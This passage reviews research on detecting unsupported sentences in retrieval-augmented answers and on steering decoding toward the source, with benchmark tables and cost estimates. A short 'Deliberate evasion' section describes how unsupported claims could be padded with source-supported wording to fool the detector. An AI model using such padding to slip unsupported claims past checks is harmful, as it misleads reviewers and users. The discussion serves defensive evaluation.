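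The scorer and the judge each have 14 billion parameters, and asking a model of this size about a sentence worked much better than comparing the sentence's probabilities. With Vicuna, a 2023 model, the probabilities instead matched human ratings far better than the model's own ratings did. Models have become much better at following instructions since then, which may explain the reversal.

### Combining the shift with a verifier

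A weaker detector can still be useful if it catches errors that a stronger one misses. To test this, Bouke trained a simple classifier on each verifier's score, the shift and the related measures. As a control, he trained another on the verifier's score, perplexity and sentence length.

| Verifier on RAGTruth | Alone | With the shift and related measures | With perplexity and length |
|---|---|---|---|
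| Entailment model, by chunk | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.736 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| AlignScore, by chunk | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| MiniCheck, by chunk | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.792 |
| MiniCheck, full source | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.823 |
| Prompted judge | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.798 |

The four weaker verifiers improved significantly, and by more than in the control, but the two strongest did not. With the added measures, MiniCheck run by chunk reached 0.832, almost the same as MiniCheck alone on the full source. A plausible explanation is that the shift gave the chunked verifiers information about the source as a whole, and added little for verifiers that already had it.

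Bouke's method of combining scores could have hidden a small benefit from adding the shift to the judge. Adding perplexity and length lowered the judge's AUC from 0.853 to 0.798, although a good classifier could have ignored them, so the method itself was harmful. On TofuEval, adding the shift and related measures lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851. Bouke tried no other way of combining scores, and this one did not significantly improve any verifier on RAGBench.

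### What the comparison costs

The main argument for the two-pass score is that it takes little computation. Bouke estimates the computation per sentence from the number of passes, the number of tokens in each pass and the size of the model. The estimates in the table are in billions of arithmetic operations.

| Method | Operations per sentence (billions) | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pass score, 1.5B scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
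| MiniCheck, full source | 717 | 0.831 |
| Trained combination, 14B scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Prompted judge, 14B | 20,376 | 0.853 |

The 1.5B scorer uses the least computation, one forty-seventh of the judge's, and has an AUC of 0.717. The trained combination has a higher AUC, 0.773, but needs nearly as much computation as the judge. The 14B two-pass score has an AUC of 0.745. If computation grows in proportion to model size, it needs about 4,000 billion operations, a fifth of the judge's total.

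MiniCheck is the stronger competitor, since it is more accurate than any version with the 14B scorer and needs less computation. The combination needs 25 times as much computation as MiniCheck. MiniCheck needs two-thirds more computation than the 1.5B scorer, but its AUC is 0.114 higher. Many users would accept the extra computation, since they would only have to download a second small model. Judging by the figures, the MiniCheck tested here had fewer than a billion parameters, because it processed about as much text as the judge with a small fraction of the computation. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck the state of the art for checking summaries. That version would need roughly half as much computation as the judge, and it may be more accurate than the one tested here.

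The judge could also use less compute. It currently processes the whole source again for every sentence, whereas the two-pass method processes it once per answer. A program could store the judge's calculations for the source and reuse them for each sentence, or put all the sentences in one prompt. Either change might remove most of the difference in compute between a judge and a two-pass scorer of the same size, although checking many sentences at once could make the judge less accurate.

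### Checking the returned passages

For each sentence, the method also returns the chunk of the source whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three people graded this chunk for 120 supported sentences, using four grades. They found that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases, and fully or partly supported it in 82.5%. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86. On a separate set of 556 supported sentences, a language model judged that the returned chunk fully or partly supported the sentence in 88.1% of cases, compared with 16.4% for a random chunk from the same source.

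Each source was divided into only five chunks, so the method narrows the search to roughly a fifth of the text. More importantly, all these sentences were supported. The method also returns a chunk for an unsupported sentence, because some chunk always has the largest drop, even if that drop is tiny. For the sentence about vegetarian and vegan dishes, it returned a customer's remarks about a bison burger and salty French fries, with a drop of 0.03 nats. An interface should therefore hide the chunk when the drop is this small, or readers may mistake it for evidence.

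### Why RAGBench is harder

On RAGBench the two-pass score reached only 0.603. Bouke attributes this mainly to parametric knowledge. RAGBench contains many factual questions, and when the scorer already gives the answer a high probability without the source, adding the source cannot raise it much. In the earlier version of his study, perplexity did slightly better on this benchmark than an untrained mix of the shift and related measures (0.62 against 0.57 with the 1.5B scorer), which is consistent with his explanation. The question format does not seem to be the cause, since the result for question answering on RAGTruth was 0.800.

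Parametric knowledge probably does not explain the whole drop, because the verifiers' scores fell as well. MiniCheck's score fell by 0.184 between RAGTruth and RAGBench, compared with 0.142 for the two-pass score, even though MiniCheck does not depend on how probable the sentence was without the source. The subject matter also casts doubt on this explanation. Most of the RAGBench sample comes from PubMedQA, whose questions are about biomedical research abstracts. In the ConSens experiments, the scorer had clearly not memorized the answers to questions about such abstracts. However, those questions asked about specific details, whereas PubMedQA's questions come from article titles, which can reveal much of the finding.

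Another possible explanation is that the program cut off the evidence, since about a quarter of the RAGBench cases exceeded its limit on source length. A supported sentence looks unsupported to every method if its evidence is missing, which would also explain why the verifiers' scores fell. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that long sources are difficult in any case. On the TRIVIA+ benchmark, every detector tested had an F1 score 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources of more than 5,000 characters than for short ones.

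But truncation can hardly explain why the trained combination reached only about 0.61 on PubMedQA. Friel and colleagues report that its questions come with four documents averaging 99 tokens, for a total of about 400, far below the 1,800-token limit. Truncation may matter in other parts of RAGBench, such as the technical-support questions, which come with five documents of about 1,800 tokens each.

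Errors in the labels are another possibility. Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on questions about a Jeep manual, and the two agreed on 95% of spans. Unsupported text is rare in this benchmark, so even a small error rate can matter. Suppose 5% of sentences are truly unsupported and GPT-4 mislabels 5% of sentences in each direction. Half of the sentences it labels unsupported would then be supported, and even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.75. The real labels are probably better than this, since Verdha trained a detector on RAGBench that reached 0.84. However, a trained detector can also learn GPT-4's labelling patterns, which an untrained score cannot do.

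The most likely explanation is that the answers are predictable and the labels are imperfect, with truncation also contributing in the longer sources. Human labels for the PubMedQA sentences would help separate the effects of the first two.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Bouke worked alone. The closest thing to an independent check on his work is a set of studies that tested other detectors on the same or similar data, and they mostly support his ranking of the methods.

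Untrained methods that do not remove the source detect unsupported text poorly. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes four detectors that use only a model's written output, for example by comparing several answers to the same question. With Qwen3 8B, their AUCs on RAGTruth were between 0.54 and 0.68. In the earlier version of Bouke's study, a method of this type scored 0.486 on sentences, slightly worse than chance.

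A prompted judge's advantage appears to depend on its size. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported text, includes tests of several judges on whole RAGTruth answers. The table shows their AUCs.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Classifier on Qwen3 4B's internal states | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
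| Qwen3 4B, trained as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

The two-pass score reaches 0.814 for whole answers across all three tasks combined, which is above the small prompted judge and around the lower end of the range for GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a prompted judge with 4 billion parameters may be no better than the two-pass score, and that training the same model makes a very large difference. Bouke's comparison does not include a judge trained on RAGTruth.

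Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, also found that small models' internal signals were more useful than their prompted judgments. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states and attention patterns of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, a classifier of this kind did better than prompting the same model as a judge. On RAGTruth's questions, their best classifier using the smallest model had an F1 of 0.637, compared with 0.623 for the best of nine prompted judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Classifiers that used only next-token predictions from one pass with the source had F1 scores of 0.43 to 0.47. They did not test what a second pass without the source would add.

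*RAGognizer* (2026) reports that trained detectors such as LettuceDetect do well on the kind of data they were trained on and worse on other data. Benchmarks can also contain accidental clues that a trained detector can learn. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered one of their datasets, a classifier that saw only the words of the answer, without the source, reached an AUC of 0.84. The two-pass score avoids both problems because it is not trained on the benchmark. Only its threshold has to change with the data.

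This argument is weaker against MiniCheck and AlignScore. Both were trained on general or synthetic examples, so a user can apply them to new documents without labelling anything. They still beat the two-pass score by more than 0.08 on TofuEval.

Combining tasks can inflate the AUC of even an untrained score. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* points out that in RAGTruth, texts written from data contain errors much more often than the other texts. If these texts also had lower shifts for some unrelated reason, the overall AUC would be too high. Bouke's results show little sign of this, because the AUCs within the three tasks (0.736 to 0.800) lie on both sides of the overall 0.773.

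### What an AUC of 0.75 means for a reviewer

The share of flags that are correct depends on how often the generator makes errors. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported text ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. The share of unsupported sentences is lower, since an answer with unsupported text usually contains some supported sentences too.

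As an illustration, suppose that 30 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported and that the reviewer wants to find 21 of them, or 70%. If the scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC determines the number of false alarms.

| Detector | AUC | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pass score | 0.75 | 21 | 324 | 6% |
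| MiniCheck, full source | 0.831 | 21 | 197 | 10% |
| Prompted judge | 0.853 | 21 | 164 | 11% |

With the two-pass score, the reviewer reads 345 sentences to find 21 errors and misses nine. Reading 345 random sentences would turn up about ten errors, so the score roughly doubles what the reviewer finds for the same effort. It is useful for deciding what to check first, but it would be a poor basis for deleting text automatically, because about 15 supported sentences would be deleted for every unsupported one. Even the judge would be wrong in about eight of every nine flags. Bouke likewise recommends the two-pass method for prioritizing human review and advises against using it to block text unsupervised.

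He also proposes a cascade, in which the low-compute score selects sentences for a stronger verifier to check. The same assumptions suggest that this would save less computation than the forty-sevenfold difference in compute implies. To pass on 90% of the errors, the 1.5B scorer, with its AUC of 0.717, would have to send about 69% of all sentences to the judge. The cascade would therefore use about 71% of the computation needed for the judge to check every sentence, and a tenth of the errors would never reach the judge. Running the full-source MiniCheck on every sentence would take far less computation.

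### Deliberate evasion

None of these tests included answers written to deceive the detector. Bouke acknowledges that someone could word an unsupported sentence so that it borrows enough from a passage for the model's predictions to change when the passage is removed. He thinks this would limit the attacker, because borrowing from a passage also brings the sentence's content closer to what the passage supports.

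An attacker may give up little when a sentence contains more than one claim. In the pottery example, a sentence naming Moreno as the founder might have six tokens with a mean shift of zero. An attacker could add that the workshop opened in 1987 in a disused mill, both of which the source states. If the addition has 14 tokens with a mean shift of 1.0, the sentence's mean rises to 0.70, although the source still doesn't support the claim about Moreno. Splitting sentences into single claims before scoring them would make this harder, but the attacker could still choose words that fit the source's topic.

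## Using the contrast to steer generation

The contrast used to score a finished answer can also guide the model as it writes. At each step of decoding, the process of choosing the next token, a program runs the model with and without the source and favours tokens that the source makes more probable. If a large increase in probability tends to go with support, text written this way should contain fewer unsupported statements.

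### From dull replies to unsupported summaries

The idea began with a different problem. Early neural chatbots often gave stock replies that suit almost any message, such as "I'm not sure". As van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe it, Li, Galley and colleagues proposed in 2016 to choose the reply with the highest PMI instead of the most probable one:

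log p(reply | message) − log p(reply).

A stock reply is probable whatever the message, so the second term cancels most of the first.

Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that a summariser similarly falls back on common words when it is unsure how to continue. They took 500 XSum reference summaries with unsupported spans marked by people, and measured the entropy of two models' predictions at each token. For the two models respectively, entropy averaged 4.20 and 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported span, 3.74 and 2.45 later in the span, and 3.69 and 2.39 at supported tokens. Snel and Oh later found a similar pattern in answers written by the models themselves.

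Their decoding rule therefore intervenes only when entropy is high:

score(token) = log p(token | source, prefix) − λ × log p(token | prefix),

where λ is 0 unless the entropy reaches a threshold. The best threshold was about 3.6 for both models. In one of them, supported tokens had a mean entropy of 3.69, so the rule probably affects many supported tokens too. The intervention is also mild. For the summariser trained only on XSum, the best λ was 0.13, whereas pure PMI would need a λ of 1.

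The two automatic measures of factuality moved in opposite directions for the new summaries. For the XSum-only summariser, FACTScore rose from 0.155 to 0.167 while FactCC fell from 0.221 to 0.193. For BART, FACTScore rose from 0.126 to 0.128 while FactCC fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because it uses a classifier trained for XSum. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, fell by about 1%, compared with 3.1% when PMI guided every token. Nobody rated the summaries by hand, so these scores are weak evidence that the source supports the new summaries better.

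### Adding the shift to the objective

Nandwani and colleagues, who used PMI-Faith to score chatbot replies, also used the shift to write them. Their method, PMI-Decode, looks for the token with the highest value of

(1 − α) × log p(token | source, dialogue, prefix) + α × shift.

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and setting it to 1 scores tokens by the shift alone. Because a token can have a large shift and still be very improbable, PMI-Decode considers only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value p.

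The table shows some of the settings tested on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset. BART generated the replies, and a separate model, BLOOM, computed the PMI-Faith scores, which are rescaled here.

| p | α | PMI-Faith | ROUGE-L | Replies with grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 6.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 24.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 54.8% |
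| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.05 | – |

For the last row, BART generated replies by maximising the shift alone, choosing from the whole vocabulary the tokens whose probability the document raised most. The replies were not English, and one begins "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph". Text can therefore have a high shift under the generator without making sense or being supported by the document. BLOOM scored these replies lower than ordinary ones, but it gave its highest score to a setting that produced grammatical errors in about a quarter of the replies.

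Nandwani and colleagues also asked people to rate replies written with more cautious settings. The table shows how often raters agreed that a reply was faithful, relevant or grammatical.

| Dataset and method | Faithful | Relevant | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial, ordinary decoding | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| MultiDoc2Dial, PMI-Decode | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| TopicalChat, ordinary decoding | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
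| TopicalChat, PMI-Decode | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Faithfulness improved on both datasets, while grammar became slightly worse. Each dataset contributed only 50 conversations, so a difference of 0.08 amounts to about four replies. One of the improved replies illustrates the method's original purpose, which was to avoid generic responses. When a user asked about a lapse in car insurance during military service, ordinary decoding produced a reply that no relevant information had been found, which occurs about 1,800 times in the training data. PMI-Decode produced the exemption procedure from the document.

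### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which most later methods build on. It adds a multiple of the shift to the log-probability with the source:

score(token) = log p(token | source, question, prefix) + α × shift.

A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. CAD with α at 1 ranks tokens in the same order as PMI-Decode with α at 0.5, because each of its scores is exactly twice as large.

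Suppose the source says that the workshop opened in 1987, but the model learned 1978 in training. Without the source, the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.02 and 1978 a probability of 0.60. With the source, these become 0.35 and 0.45, so the wrong year is still more probable. With α set to 1, CAD multiplies 0.35 by 17.5 and 0.45 by 0.75, which makes 1987 about 18 times as probable as 1978.

Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer. The share of answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA 30B, but only from 73.0% to 77.1% for the larger FLAN-T5 model, which already followed the passages much better. For LLaMA's summaries, an automatic factuality score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Part of that improvement may come from less random sampling. When the model gives all tokens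 nearly equal probability without the source, CAD with α at 0.5 has almost the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.67.

CAD can also replace a correct answer that the source supports. Suppose the source names Paris as the capital of France and also mentions the Seine. Adding the source raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.97 and that of "Seine" from 0.0001 to 0.02. With α at 1, "Paris" gets a weight of 0.99 and "Seine" gets 4.0, so CAD ranks the wrong word first. This happens because "Paris" was already so probable without the source that its probability could barely rise.

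*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a case in which a passage lists the years the US hockey team won Olympic gold. Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "1960", which counts as correct, but with CAD it answered "not provided".

### Adjusting the contrast token by token

Newer methods try to use a strong contrast only where it helps. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put several of them into one formula, which can be written as

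score(token) = log p(token | question, prefix) + τ × shift.

The model ignores the source when τ is 0 and decodes normally with the source when τ is 1. CAD sets τ to 1 + α, so it counts the shift more than once. The main successors differ in how they choose τ or in what they compare:

- AdaCAD sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, so it intervenes little where they agree.
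- CoCoA, by Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), also considers how much the source reduces entropy and how far the top token leads the second.
- No-Worse CAD, by Tao and Agrawal (2026), uses the prediction without the source if the two predictions are similar and the one without the source is confident. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the source, and it resorts to a contrast only if that prediction is uncertain.
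- Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), by Jiang and colleagues, sets τ above 1 if the top token is more probable with the source than without it, and below 1 otherwise.
- Factorized contrastive decoding, from *Two Views, Two Strengths*, makes two separate comparisons. One replaces the passage with an unrelated one, and the other replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it.

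The program in *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first writes an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words occur in the passage. If they don't, it tries up to two replacements written with a contrast.

The table combines results from the two papers by Lee and colleagues, which use the same baseline runs. The scores are averages over six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Counterfactual passages contain deliberately false statements, and an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the passage.

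| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

CAD gains 7.8 points where the passage contradicts the model and loses 2.1 where they agree. AdaCAD and No-Worse CAD avoid the loss but give up much or nearly all of the gain. Accept-or-Repair does best in both cases, mainly because it doesn't change supported answers. Its simple word check suits these tests, where most answers are short phrases from the passage, but it would not work for paraphrased or longer text.

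CoCoA is missing from this comparison, and results for it conflict. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B averaged 71.7% accuracy with CoCoA across six question-answering datasets, compared with 60.4% with ordinary decoding. On a partly different set of tests, Jiang and colleagues measured 23.5% for CoCoA and 35.4% for ordinary decoding. One reason may be a default setting in the released code that prevents very short answers. When Tao and Agrawal switched it off, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with distracting passages rose from 17.6% to 64.6%.

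The published formula is also puzzling because it limits τ to values between 0 and 1. Those values could only move the output closer to the model's memory, yet CoCoA's largest gains are on passages that contradict that memory. Jiang and colleagues list a version that adds a constant, which allows τ to exceed 1.

### When the source is wrong or irrelevant

Shi and colleagues point out that CAD has no effect if a source leaves the predictions unchanged, but in practice even an unhelpful passage changes them. Tao and Agrawal gave models questions with distracting passages, which mention a related but wrong fact, such as a nearby year. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.4% of these questions correctly without the passage, 36.2% with it, and 11.4% with both the passage and CAD. No-Worse CAD reached 66.0% in this test, but its accuracy was as low as 30% with the same kind of passage in the paper's other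 tables, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

CAD sometimes failed even when the passage restated the right answer. One passage says that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. Given this passage, ordinary decoding correctly answered "Michael Gambon", but CAD gave the unsupported answer "Richard Harris" because it favours a high shift.

To test the effect of wrong sources, Jiang and colleagues first identified which facts each model knew, then paired the questions with correct or altered passages. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were exactly correct, judged against the facts rather than the passage.

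| Method | Model wrong, source right | Model right, source wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

When the source is wrong, ordinary decoding already loses nearly all the correct answers, so the contrast can lose few more. ARR recovers a third of the lost answers for this model and 16% to 23% for the other three. On those three models, it was 2 to 4 points worse than ordinary decoding when only the source was right. ARR relies on the model's confidence and cannot check whether a source is true, so it will still follow a false passage that makes the model confident.

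The answers ARR recovers in the middle column are true but unsupported, such as "Paris" when the passage gives Lyon as the capital of France. A decoder that improves accuracy this way makes the text less faithful to its source.

CAD does poorly when both are right for a different reason. A strong contrast often changes where an answer ends, and exact scoring rejects answers with extra or missing words. Llama 3 8B named the correct country but then kept copying from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". The prefix effect may explain the second error, because it limits how much the source can raise the surname's probability. If the source raises the probability of stopping more than that of the surname, a strong contrast ends the answer too early.

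### What steering adds to the case for detection

The strongest evidence comes from evaluators that were not used to generate the text, such as the human raters of PMI-Decode. Khandelwal and colleagues used the verifier MiniCheck to score long answers by Llama 3.1 70B on five datasets. The average score rose from 75.9 with ordinary decoding to 76.4 with CAD, 78.3 with AdaCAD and 79.5 with CoCoA. This suggests that favouring words the source makes more likely can slightly improve how well the source supports the text. The effect depends on the model, however. In summaries scored by AlignScore, Tao and Agrawal found that CAD raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 74.8 to 77.4 but lowered that of Ministral 3 8B from 68.9 to 64.6.

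*Two Views, Two Strengths* also tests how much of the difference between the two passes comes from the source passage. Asking the question alone removes the passage and changes the instruction that refers to it, and either change could lower the log-probability. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the passage and kept the instruction, the drop was typically 85% as large as with the question alone, so most of the drop in these tests came from the passage.

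*Accept or Repair* directly tests the shift as a detector. Lee and colleagues used different scores to choose which answers CAD should replace, with the same number of replacements for each score. The table shows the change from ordinary sampling.

| How the program chose answers to replace | NQ-Swap | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | +5.5 | −2.1 |
| Lowest probability | +4.2 | +0.2 |
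| Smallest gain in probability from the passage | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| Entailment model | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Words missing from the passage | +5.9 | +1.3 |

The gain in probability was useful on NQ-Swap, where it beat the entailment model. On ordinary passages it did worse than the answer's probability alone, probably because it selected correct answers that the model already knew. Checking whether the answer's words occurred in the passage worked best on both. A detector for short answers copied from a passage should therefore try this check before computing any shift.

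Once a program has used the shift to write an answer, a high shift is no longer independent evidence that the source supports the answer. Suppose a model can choose among ten invented names for the workshop's founder, and the names' shifts are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 nat. A detector that flags shifts below 1 nat would flag a randomly chosen name 84% of the time. If the decoder picks the name with the highest shift, that shift averages 1.54 nats and the detector flags the name only 18% of the time, although the source supports none of the ten.

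Training a generator to raise its own shift would have the same effect, because it would reinforce any high-scoring wording, supported or not. Scoring the answer with a different model helps only partly. BLOOM gave BART's gibberish a low score, but two models trained on similar text will often assign high shifts to the same unsupported words. A developer who uses the shift for decoding or training therefore needs human ratings, or a verifier that wasn't used for either, to tell whether support has improved.
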